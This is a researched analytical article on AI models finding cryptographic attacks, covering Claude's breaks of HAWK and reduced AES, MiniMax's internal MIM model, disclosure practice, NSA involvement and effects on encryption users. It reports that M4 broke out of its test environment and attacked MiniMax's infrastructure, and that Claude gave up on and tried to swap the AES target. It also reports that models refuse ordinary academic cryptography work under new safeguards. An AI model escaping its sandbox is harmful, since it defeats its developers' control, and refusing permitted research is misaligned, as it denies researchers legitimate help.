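One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, worked on HAWK with Claude Mythos Preview over a week. Several agents worked together, with mathematical software and access to published papers, and began with an extensive literature review. According to Anthropic, human input was limited to project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use to check calculations.

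Two of the agents investigated the idea that became the attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that it worked. The 60 hours of work cost about $100,000 in computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

### Anthropic's account of AES

The other attack was on AES reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, and the researcher contributed mainly persistence. The researcher built a framework in which Claude could propose and test hypotheses, then asked for an attack better than the best published one. The first runs found nothing. Claude wrote that the problem was "just genuinely hard" and that the target would have to change. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* calls this a refusal, but Claude had judged the task to be hopeless rather than harmful.

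The researcher answered that models "need a good amount of prompting" because they think the problem is impossible and don't try. Claude then rewrote the framework to include instructions for agents to look for new ideas. This led to progress on 6 rounds, and the researcher asked for 7. Over the next three days, the researcher sent Claude only three substantive messages. He or she first complained that Claude was still looking for simple attacks, then told it not to switch to another cipher, and finally asked again for difficult findings.

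None of these messages contains any mathematics, so Anthropic can fairly say that Claude discovered the attack almost entirely autonomously, if "discovered" means coming up with the mathematical idea. But Claude had already given up once and later tried to change the target, so it probably would not have found an attack on 7 rounds without the messages.

In one stage of the earlier attack, the analyst has to try 256 values and look each one up in a large table. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. Sorting the digits of a number produces a simpler fingerprint. Someone who knows that a code contains 1, 2 and 3 but not their order would need six lookups in an ordinary list, but only one in a list that stores every code with its digits sorted. Claude's fingerprint takes longer to compute than the original values, which offsets part of the saving.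 Together with several other improvements, it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

In a short summary, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Willison (2026) called the prompts, which Anthropic published with their spelling mistakes, the best part of the announcement. He also linked the prompts to the 60 hours of work, but those hours were spent on HAWK. The AES attack took about a week and a billion output tokens (words or parts of words), and cost about $100,000.

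### Who checked the results

The AES attack requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can test it by running it. Two researchers checked the argument instead, and they needed nearly a month to become confident that the method, which Claude had developed in a week, was correct. Anthropic puts the total at several hundred hours, including the time its staff spent learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the program could recover actual keys.

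Most of MIM's results are practical attacks, so MiniMax's researchers may have needed little time to confirm them. The exceptions are the theoretical records on 9 to 12 rounds of ARADI, which, like the AES attack, have to be checked by reading the derivation. The statement that the team "verified" the findings is least informative for these records. TechNode does not report how the team verified the findings, how long it took or whether any outside cryptographer took part. Anthropic consulted academics about the validity of its findings before publishing them.

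People still have questions to answer after a successful run. In July, Anthropic had a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovered keys in under an hour on a desktop computer, but Anthropic postponed publishing the full results because its researchers still had to work out exactly how much data it needs and why some keys are harder to recover. Someone also has to establish that a result is new. A test program can confirm that a forged signature is valid, but words such as "first" and "unreported", which MiniMax uses often, require a literature search. It is not known whether MIM or the researchers did one.

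The amount of work behind "organised and verified" depends on how many of the model's ideas were wrong. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports that models propose many lines of attack and that almost none survive an exact test. In the paper's workflow, agents generate, test and refine ideas, then hand over candidate findings with an exact example, controls, code and a record of the run. A researcher decides whether the evidence amounts to a break, a lesser defect or only a gap in what the scheme guarantees. Eight published schemes failed under this workflow. The paper lists three other targets, which yielded no attack, separately so that readers don't mistake a narrower guarantee for a break.

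If what MIM produced was similar, sorting it was a substantial part of the project. If MIM instead tested its own ideas and output only working programs, MiniMax's researchers may have done little more than rerun them.

### How blind the runs were

MiniMax calls only one of its benchmark examples, the attack on Waterfall-256, "blind", but 高 writes that MIM received no hints in any of the Tier 2 tests. In the benchmark's set-up, which MiniMax says it used, every agent is told that an efficient attack on its target exists. This reveals nothing about the mathematics, but it counters the assumption that ended Claude's first AES runs, that there was nothing to find. If MiniMax kept the benchmark's instructions, MIM had this assurance from the start.

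MIM started its work on HAWK from Anthropic's published attack, so "no hints" cannot describe that work. For COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI, it is unclear whether the researchers gave MIM only the published papers and code or also suggested where to look.

### Time, cost and failed attempts

MiniMax's account of the benchmark runs gives the running times of finished attacks, some to a thousandth of a second, but not how long MIM took to find them or what the search cost. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网 gives these figures. The benchmark's standard limit would allow four hours of study per scheme over two attempts. That would be very little time to find the attack on LOCKER, compared with 60 hours for HAWK.

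But some of the published work must have gone beyond the timed runs, which had a four-hour limit. Winning the benchmark tasks did not require testing MIM's LOCKER method on 27 configurations or producing the separate fast and stable versions of the Waterfall program that 高 mentions. Either MIM or someone else kept developing these attacks outside those runs.

Running time alone would not be enough to compare the two companies' models. Claude produced several hundred million tokens during the three days of messages about AES. Even 300 million would average more than 1,100 tokens per second, which suggests that many agents were working in parallel. The HAWK work cost nearly $1,700 per hour of elapsed time. If MIM found an attack in ten hours, a fair comparison would also require knowing whether it ran one agent or a thousand.

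The number of failures is missing too, apart from the 13 configurations on which MIM did not improve on the best published result. Anthropic also gives no total for the schemes on which Claude made no progress, though it describes the unsuccessful early runs on AES and mentions only small gains against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. It presents the attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found, so they are not typical of what Claude produces for $100,000.

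Readers could answer some of these questions from the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working on a problem. A trace of the Waterfall run, for instance, could show whether MIM started from an earlier theoretical attack and whether a researcher intervened. MiniMax cites MIM's "independent reasoning traces" as evidence that the model can analyse the mathematics directly. According to TechNode, the public repository contains papers and code, but no report mentions traces among its contents.

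Anthropic published such a trace for the session in which Claude found the central idea of the AES attack. In it, Claude reviews earlier agents' findings, proposes and rejects several transformations, and then tests the one that works. The trace supports the claim that the idea came from the model, but Anthropic chose the excerpt, and it covers only part of a project that produced a billion tokens.

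### What is known about MIM

MiniMax describes MIM as an "internal-only research model". The name may be just a label for the publication, since the post introduces it with "that we will call". 凤凰网 cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that MIM is an entirely new model, not a version of one already released.

MiniMax does not say whether MIM is a general model or one trained specially for mathematics or cryptography. A general model with these abilities would be more significant, because other developers could reach the same level without aiming for it. MIM's size, training data and training cutoff date are also unknown. The cutoff date matters for the older targets and for HAWK, since a model trained after July 2026 could have learned Anthropic's attack from its training data.

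Much more is public about M4, the flagship model that MiniMax released two weeks after the cryptanalysis post. MiniMax says in its announcement that M4 uses 66 billion of its parameters for each token, and that the company trained specialist models in 28 domains and merged them. The list of M4's strengths at the start of the announcement includes coding, chip design and finance, but not cryptanalysis.

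As far as is known, MiniMax has not said whether MIM is an early version of M4, one of its specialist models or a separate project. The dates do not settle the question, because M4 was also "new and unreleased" on 23 November. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) treats them as two models, but it is a brief second-hand report and gives no technical details about MIM. M4's specifications and test scores are therefore not reliable evidence of what MIM is or what it cost to run.

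## Disclosure and access to the model

MiniMax told the designers of the schemes about its attacks before publishing them. It then released technical reports and working code, which let outside researchers rerun the attacks. It kept MIM inside the company, so they cannot repeat the search that found the attacks.

### Notice to the designers

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people responsible for a product about a flaw and giving them time to act before making it public. It is unclear how much time MiniMax gave the designers and whether any of them replied. Not replying would not be unusual, since HAWK's designers, for example, never answered the researchers who reported timing problems in their code.

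The value of advance notice depends on the scheme. The DRS team could correct its mistyped operator in minutes, if anyone still maintains the code. Waterfall-256 has no quick fix because the flaw is in its mixing, but it has no obvious users to protect. SBC-VOLE already had a published forgery attack. The organisers of the McEliece challenge posted their keys so that people would break them.

ARADI's designers work for the US National Security Agency (NSA), so warning them would have meant a Chinese company reporting its findings to an American intelligence agency. But none of MIM's attacks on ARADI, practical or theoretical, goes beyond 12 of the 16 rounds, so they do not endanger users of the full cipher. Cryptographers routinely publish such results without warning the designers.

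Notice mattered most for COLM, which is in the CAESAR portfolio. No major internet protocol depends on it, but smaller products may have adopted it on the committee's recommendation, and nobody keeps a register of them. Its designers could reach unknown users only by publishing a warning, which would also tell attackers that a forgery exists.

### The case for publishing the code

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer, makes the main argument for releasing code in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). When an attack finishes in a few hours, its discoverers can release the program so that anyone can confirm that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. Green was writing about HAWK, but the argument applies equally to most of MIM's results.

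MiniMax could have proved many of its breaks without revealing how they work. A sceptic could generate a fresh key pair, send MiniMax the public half and ask for the private half. With the miniature RSA key, the sceptic would send 33 and get back 3 and 11, which would prove that MiniMax can factor 33 without revealing its method.

Such a test does not show how much computing power the attack needs, however, because an answer that arrives after two seconds could come from one processor core or from a thousand. It also does not show whether the attack exploits the design or a bug in the reference code, which was the problem with the earlier attacks on Blender-256. The designers would learn that their scheme is broken but not why, so they could neither repair it nor avoid the same mistake in the next one. Published code lets outsiders investigate all of this.

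Code is less useful for theoretical attacks. Green notes that a speedup like the one against reduced AES is much harder to check. A proof that a computer can verify would help, but human experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. The written report is therefore more important than any program for MIM's records on 9 to 12 rounds of ARADI.

The risk of publishing also looks small, because the targets are not in general use. Anthropic made the same argument in July about its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, writing that "no production software will have to change". Green considered the timing ideal, because the world is now moving from RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography to post-quantum schemes based on newer problems (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attack published now can still influence which schemes people adopt, while the same attack ten years later might force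 them to replace a system they had only just installed.

### The case for caution

An attack on an abandoned scheme may contain a method that works on a scheme people use. Olejnik and Naskrecki, whose agents found failures in eight published schemes, report that two kinds of mistake recurred. In the first, a public part of the scheme exposes or destroys a relationship that it should keep hidden. In the second, some of the scheme's values do not follow the probability distribution its designers claim.

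One form of the first mistake occurs when a payment program joins the account number and the amount before hashing them, without marking where one ends and the other begins. Account 12 with the amount 345 becomes 12345, and so does account 123 with the amount 45, so the two payments have the same hash however good the hash function is. Knowing about this mistake helps attackers find it elsewhere, but it also helps designers and reviewers, and Olejnik and Naskrecki consider the recurring mistakes more useful to name than the individual targets.

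MIM's work includes two examples of methods being reused. Its attack on LOCKER also beat the best published result on some other rank-metric configurations, and its HAWK program built on an attack that Anthropic had published four months earlier. Open research is supposed to work this way, but Anthropic had no control over who would use its method or for what purpose.

Publishing an attack can also allow a model to carry it out when the model could not have found it on its own. In *CryptanalysisBench*, a description of the known attack helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but made little difference to two other models.

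The best argument for caution is that nobody can tell in advance which results will become dangerous. Van Gent and Pulles's 2025 result on HAWK broke nothing at the time, but a year later it became the final step of Anthropic's attack. A company that checks only whether its targets are in use today could miss this kind of connection.

The case for publishing is even stronger for MiniMax's targets. Most of the attacks depend closely on details of one scheme, such as the way Waterfall mixes its input or a typing error in DRS. The rank-metric method is more general, but it threatens a family of schemes that NIST dropped years ago. The McEliece solver targets a system that some people use, but it would have to improve enormously to threaten a real key. COLM is the only target for which publishing a warning some months before the code would have had an obvious purpose.

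### Access to MIM

MIM's weights cannot be downloaded, and it has no API through which outside programs could use it. According to CoinLab, qualified researchers can request access by email. It is unclear who counts as qualified, how many people have applied and whether MiniMax has accepted any.

Publishing the programs while withholding the model is consistent. Each program attacks one scheme or a small family of schemes, and its users can see which. Someone with access to MIM could choose the next target, including a cipher in daily use, and would not have to disclose the result.

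Without access to MIM, outsiders can't measure how often it fails. A researcher with access could run it on schemes that MiniMax did not select and count the failures, which would fill the largest gap in the company's account. The researcher would need permission to choose the targets and to publish bad results as well as good ones. If MiniMax grants access only for joint projects, the gap will remain.

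### The restrictions on M4

MiniMax had to decide about access again in December, when it released M4. Unlike the internal model, M4 was a commercial product, and customers expected to be able to download it.

MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the company will provide the restricted capabilities separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". CoinLab describes the recipients of this fuller "cyber edition" only as vetted research institutions and omits the word "domestic", a restriction that would exclude cryptographers outside China.

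The company also delayed the release of M4's weights, the files needed to run or modify the model independently. Li Guancheng, MiniMax's head of AI safety, explained the delay to the South China Morning Post. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the interview, *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, and the company was worried about the model's ability to break encryption. Submitted algorithms are only candidates for standards, so Li's statement does not contradict MiniMax's assurance in November about AES, RSA and SHA-256.

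Hardly anyone uses the schemes M4 has broken, so MiniMax probably restricted the model because it is more worried about what someone else might use it to break. Anyone who downloaded the model could choose targets outside the fixed list covered by the November release.

Ma adds that, according to MiniMax, M4 broke peer-reviewed modern schemes during its evaluation and training, and that these schemes had no publicly reported breaks. This closely resembles the company's description of MIM's work in November. Either MIM is a version of M4, or MiniMax has at least two models with this ability. In either case, keeping MIM internal would achieve little if anyone could download M4 with its full capabilities.

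A delay makes sense because a company cannot take weights back after releasing them. As long as M4 runs on MiniMax's servers, the company can refuse requests, look for misuse and tighten its rules when it discovers a problem. Someone who has the weights can run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing. MiniMax would have to remove M4's ability to find cryptographic attacks before release, or accept that the ability will spread. AIAIAI.FYI gives no new release date.

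Other Chinese developers have also become more careful. DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced new restrictions. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Ma that the trend was toward a higher threshold for the most capable systems and was "not an abandonment of open sourcing".

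### How Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack

Anthropic had also used coordinated disclosure in July for its attack on HAWK. Disclosure mattered more there than for most of MIM's targets because HAWK was still competing to become a standard. Its designers had to decide whether to repair or withdraw it, and NIST had to know about the attack before spending more time on it.

The designers withdrew HAWK within a day, very fast for a decision about years of work. They may have received the details well before the announcement. The program may also have convinced them quickly, since it recovers real keys for the small challenge version. As with MiniMax, the length of the notice is not public.

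In July, Anthropic published a paper and a program that others could run, much as MiniMax did in November. In December, Anthropic took a very different approach.

### The joint statement of 5 December

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not name the affected algorithms or say whether they found the same weaknesses.

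The companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

| | Anthropic, July | MiniMax, November | Anthropic and OpenAI, December |
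|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A candidate standard | Old candidates, academic designs and challenge keys | Cryptography in use on the internet |
| Told first | HAWK's designers | The schemes' designers | The US government |
| Published | Paper and code | Reports and code | A statement without methods or algorithm names |

The treatment differs because of what each attack targets. No software update can repair a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who relies on the affected scheme has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the replacement in their own systems forward by several years, but still expect it to continue into the first half of 2027. Publishing a working method now would let attackers start using it long before most organisations had replaced the scheme.

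Secrecy also prevents everyone but the few people with access from checking the findings, estimating how serious they are or working out which systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) warns that only the two companies and the officials they consult will know where the weak points are. The companies do at least recommend a replacement, NIST's post-quantum standards, which an organisation can adopt without knowing what is wrong with its present system.

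Other laboratories now know, even from this brief statement, that weaknesses exist in cryptography people use and that AI models can find them. This gives them a reason to keep searching after their first attempts fail, whereas Claude's first attempts to improve the attack on AES ended because the model assumed that there was nothing to find. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

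### The NSA's reported request

Two days before the joint statement, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the article, the agency also asked them to limit any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. When Faisal wrote, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report.

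The discussions had begun in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that the administration then asked the laboratories to pause, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

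Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research in their statement and do not mention a pause. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A complete halt therefore seems unlikely, but they could still have agreed to work in smaller teams.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing the reports. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the NSA said its cooperation with the laboratories was meant to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress. This response is compatible with the reported request, because an agency could ask for a pause to keep findings from spies and still say it doesn't want to hold back technology.

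### Restrictions on other researchers

The restrictions soon affected people who had not made any of the discoveries. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes that Anthropic announced a change to its usage policy while he was working on his essay. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The safeguards also apply to customers Anthropic has already vetted for security work.

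Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, or about one in 17,000. It could still affect a large share of cryptographers. If one session in 10,000 were cryptographic research, 0.006 per cent of all sessions would equal 60 per cent of those research sessions.

Read literally, the policy would allow much of what MIM did, since a hash function from 2008 is not widely used cryptography. But Anthropic concedes that in practice the safeguards may also block work the policy permits, including designing new cryptography and researching number theory. Colleagues have told Grubbs that models now refuse requests for help with ordinary academic research that the same models would have accepted weeks earlier.

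Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that broad restrictions would hurt defenders first. Engineers who have to replace vulnerable cryptography need to understand the attack, find the affected systems and compare alternatives. AI models could help with all of this. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers do not get them.

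The US government may also take over some of the decisions. *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the government to oversee such research, and that the NSA is considering security clearances for the people who do it. Many academic cryptographers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance. If MiniMax gives M4's fuller version only to Chinese institutions, they could not use that either, and their remaining option would be to email MiniMax and ask for access to MIM.

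## Reception and meaning for encryption in use

AI researchers and cryptographers noticed the release within days. 高 reports that members of Anthropic's team reposted it and that Henry Yuen, a quantum cryptography expert at Columbia University, used it as an example in a recent talk, about nine minutes into the recording. These reactions show interest but don't confirm the results, since people can repost the release or cite it in a talk without rerunning the code.

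The Chinese press quoted experts at greater length but did not name them, so readers cannot judge their expertise or interests. One of the cryptographers 高 quoted thought the attack on ARADI would push designers to build more secure ciphers. The experts quoted in 21世纪经济报道 saw both opportunities and risks in combining AI with cryptography.

The cryptographer Cong Ling reacted more dramatically four months earlier, after the attack on HAWK. In a 30 July message to NIST's post-quantum forum, which Saarinen reproduces, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that, in the worst case, AI would break every cryptosystem people have designed. MiniMax's results fall far short of that, since none of them affects a major standard.

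### Five tests for the Waterfall-256 collision

The cryptographer who had worked on the Beijing Olympics gave five tests for a sound result. Waterfall-256 is a good case to try them on because an earlier attack provides a baseline. *Collision Attack on the Waterfall Hash Function* (Fluhrer, 2008) described a method that appeared to find collisions in about 2⁷⁰ steps, whatever the length of the output, though Fluhrer added the caveat "if correct".

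| Test | MIM's attack on Waterfall-256 |
|---|---|
| Stated rules | Passes: the attacker knows the algorithm, chooses both inputs and needs no key or queries |
| Executable method | Passes: a program carries out the attack |
| Checkable outcome | Passes: two different inputs have the same hash |
| Stated cost | Mostly passes: MiniMax gives the time and number of cores, but not the memory |
| Repeatability and outside review | Depends on people outside MiniMax |

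The missing memory figure matters little, because MiniMax says it used the benchmark's set-up, which allows 20 gigabytes of memory. The attack should therefore fit on a well-equipped desktop computer.

MIM's attack is impressively fast even compared with Fluhrer's. Its program finishes in about 2²⁷ processor cycles. Even if each of Fluhrer's steps took only one cycle, MIM's attack would be 2⁴³ (nearly nine trillion) times faster.

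The older attack was closer to feasible than 高's estimate of more than ten thousand years on a supercomputer suggests. A single core completing three billion steps per second would need about 12,500 years for 2⁷⁰ steps, so the estimate fits one core much better than a supercomputer. Even if each step took 10,000 cycles, a machine with ten million such cores would finish in about 12 years if it had enough memory. That is expensive, but far closer to feasible than the 2¹²⁸ hash computations of random guessing.

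MiniMax cannot pass the fifth test alone, but it has made the test easy for others to run. At 0.045 seconds per collision, one core should produce 80,000 collisions in an hour, enough to measure the average time as well as the fastest. A reviewer should also write a new implementation of Waterfall from its specification and hash the colliding inputs with it, to rule out a bug like Blender-256's. Reading the derivation would take longer, but it could settle how much MIM's idea draws on Fluhrer's.

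### Where the headlines went too far

MIM found the first actual collisions in Waterfall, but Fluhrer had published the theoretical attack in December 2008, the year Waterfall entered its competition. 高's headline describes the result as cracking an 18-year-old unsolved case in milliseconds, which overstates a narrower but still substantial achievement.

Faisal makes a similar mistake by leaving out the word "practical". The summary under the headline says the designs had "no known attacks", while the article says they had no known practical break. The opening sentence also says cryptographers thought such results were still years away, but Anthropic had published a working attack on the HAWK-256 challenge four months earlier, and the July models had already broken two full-strength designs in the benchmark.

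Besides its headline question about blockchain assets, 21世纪经济报道 asked whether encrypted messages and bank transactions are still safe. Readers who see only the headline would miss the experts' reassurance. In its story on M4, AIAIAI.FYI warns that everyone who relies on encryption for bank data and messages would face more risk if AI could defeat it. This is true, but an attack on candidate algorithms is weak evidence that AI can defeat the encryption people rely on.

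Other outlets were more careful. TechNode referred to "experimental cryptographic schemes". Seyfferth's (2026) German headline, *MiniMax-KI soll Verschlüsselungen aus der Forschung geknackt haben*, limited the news to encryption "from research" and used the verb "soll" to mark it as reported rather than established.

### The cryptocurrency scare

Bitcoin uses SHA-256 and, for most of its signatures, an elliptic-curve scheme called ECDSA. MIM's published attacks affect neither. To steal bitcoins, a thief would normally have to work out an owner's private key from the public one, and a collision in Waterfall does not help with that.

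The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake had already argued in October, the month before the release, that AI might break elliptic-curve cryptography before large quantum computers exist. According to *擅长数学的AI，能否成为“解密高手”* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), Drake advised holders to move most of their funds to new addresses that had never signed a transaction. A typical Bitcoin address is a hash of the public key, and the owner reveals the key itself only when spending, so an attacker has no public key to work from before then.

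Yehuda Lindell, who leads the cryptography team at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say such things without evidence. Coinbase has an interest in keeping its customers calm, but Lindell was right that nobody had presented an attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, did not recommend moving funds immediately but thought unused addresses were a good idea for anyone who found them convenient.

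Cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value in early December. FintecDaily's *人工智能与密码学* (2026) links the fall to US government warnings that began on 2 December. The NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because of findings that American AI companies had disclosed privately. Soon afterwards, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in a joint statement that the latest models could solve some previously unsolved mathematical problems. FintecDaily adds that sentiment drove much of the selling and that some of the information was not new.

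MiniMax's results had been public for more than a week by then, so they are unlikely to have caused the fall. The two stories are easy to confuse because both involve an unreleased model and broken cryptography. But the American companies said that their findings concern cryptography in use, which is the difference that matters to investors.

### People who rely on encryption

Nobody needs to move money, change a password or replace a certificate because of MiniMax's release. But anyone whose product uses COLM should plan to replace it because of MIM's forgery attack.

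For everyone else, ordinary software flaws are a more immediate risk than new mathematical attacks. Ma reports that M4 found and patched many previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code used in production. It also combined several flaws to break out of its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. Someone who takes over a phone through such a flaw can read messages before the phone encrypts them, however strong the cipher is. Software updates protect against this and are also how most people will receive post-quantum cryptography.

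Organisations with long-lived secrets have a harder problem, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. If a clinic's records have to stay secret for 20 years and the clinic needs five years to replace its encryption, the last records it sends under the old system must stay secret until 25 years from now. The usual worry is that a quantum computer will arrive before then. On 30 November, 21世纪经济报道 pointed out that AI could shorten the time available, since an attacker who found a better way to break the encryption with existing computers would not have to wait for a quantum one.

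MiniMax's results are a good reason to start replacing RSA and elliptic-curve encryption early, but they do not show how long either will remain secure. Breaking a discarded hash function or a small McEliece key is almost no help in predicting when someone will break RSA.

Replacing one scheme with another also carries a risk, because post-quantum schemes are newer and have been broken more often. As a conservative long-term plan, Lindell recommends that systems combine several algorithms. In the earlier bank example, the sender could add two secret numbers to the amount, 274 and 519, and exchange each with a different method. Added without carrying, they make 783, so an amount of 100 becomes 883. A thief who breaks one method and learns 274 still cannot read the amount without 519. Combining algorithms requires more data and computation for every connection.

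Some systems are also much harder to change than others. A bank can replace its cryptography on its own. Yan Lixin of Fudan University says that Bitcoin's biggest difficulty is getting the whole world to change its locks together, according to a headline in *AI密码学恐慌席卷币圈* (2026), a collection of articles from China's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻).

### Designers of new schemes

Designers should now expect someone to run a strong model on their scheme soon after they publish it, so it makes sense to run one themselves before publishing. Fixing a flaw found in a draft takes some work, but HAWK lost a place in the third round because its flaw was found after publication.

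Models can also test attacks that others claim to have found. In June 2026, Ling and three colleagues published a paper arguing that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the key size. The argument depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

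In the tests, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded at size 8, and none of 51 succeeded at size 16. The absence of successes at size 16 proves little alone, because at the size 8 success rate about 70 per cent of batches of 51 trials would also contain none. Better evidence against the paper's claim came from a quantity closely related to the number of attempts the attack needs. It grew 361-fold when the size doubled, while the claim allowed for roughly eightfold growth. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the analysis on 5 July.

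Anthropic published a working attack on HAWK only 23 days after that failed one. Designers therefore gain little security from refuting a particular attack, with or without AI, because the next one may use a different idea.

Security proofs need more checking too. Saarinen notes that the full versions of some conference papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers did not have to read. He expects conferences that already ask for working code to start asking for proofs that a computer can check, at least when the proof is a paper's main contribution. Computer checking would catch gaps like the one in OCB2, but not attacks that the proof's definitions leave out, such as those that measure how long a program takes to run.

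### Standards bodies

NIST could run models on every candidate before deciding which ones to advance. HAWK is the best argument for doing so. When NIST advanced it in May, the agency praised its performance and encouraged further study of the mathematical problem behind it, particularly in the kind of number system HAWK uses. Anthropic published its attack 75 days later, exploiting symmetries of that number system that nobody had yet studied thoroughly enough.

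The search cost about $100,000. Spending the same on each of the 69 first-round submissions in the 2017 competition would have cost about $6.9 million, far less than replacing a finished standard in banks, browsers and government systems.

A model's failure to find an attack would be harder to interpret. Attacks eventually broke 33 of those 69 submissions. If a model had found the flaws in 20 of the 33 at the start, 13 of the remaining 49 schemes, or 27 per cent, would still have been weak. That is lower than the original 48 per cent, but far too high for NIST to skip the years of public review.

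The calculation also depends on the model's success rate, which can't be determined from a list of successes like MiniMax's. NIST would have to measure it by testing the model on schemes whose flaws became public after its training ended, as *CryptanalysisBench* did with AIMer. NIST should also use models from several developers. Saarinen has such models check each other's work because they were trained differently. If designers and NIST all relied on the same model, a flaw that it tends to miss could go undetected at every stage.

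### What laboratories have tested

The experts in 21世纪经济报道 want laboratories to disclose their tests of deployed systems and the results, which would benefit both standards bodies and users. They had reason to ask, because companies may already have been doing such work in private. According to 科技日报, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that his sources said AI companies had quietly begun to study whether their latest internal models could break the most important protocols. Drake had noticed that none of the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released contained a breakthrough in cryptography, and suspected that someone had held such work back.

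Anthropic and OpenAI answered part of the question in their December statement. In its assurance about AES, RSA and SHA-256, MiniMax did not say whether it had ever tried MIM on them.

A useful disclosure would state the system, the amount of computing power and the result, even if the attempt failed. If a laboratory reported that it had spent a million dollars attacking AES without progress, users would have some evidence of the cipher's strength. Without such reports, users cannot tell whether nobody has tried, an attempt failed or one succeeded.

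### MiniMax among the laboratories

Li Guancheng, MiniMax's head of AI safety, has said that the company's cryptanalysis still trails OpenAI's. The remark is more credible than a boast would be, because companies rarely volunteer that a competitor is ahead. But outsiders can't check it while OpenAI keeps its methods and targets secret.

MiniMax is easier to compare with Anthropic because both companies have published attacks. Anthropic's work on HAWK contained the more important idea, and its attack on 7-round AES improved on years of work by specialists. MiniMax has published practical attacks on a wider range of schemes and a faster program for HAWK. On this evidence, MiniMax's work is close behind Anthropic's July work. The challenge speedups do not change that ranking because they mostly come from better versions of known attacks.

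Researchers outside large laboratories are also getting such results. By August, Saarinen, of Tampere University in Finland, had used AI-assisted experiments to extend a known attack on McEliece and recovered five private keys from the TII challenge. No one had solved an instance labelled above 83 bits by the contest's deadline in May 2024. Saarinen's program solved the instance labelled 252 in six minutes and 15 seconds on a 12-core laptop, with less than 3 gigabytes of memory. The one labelled 213 took six hours and 45 minutes on a larger server, which is further evidence that the labels are a poor guide to difficulty. Under the contest's rules, the five keys would have been worth $50,000.
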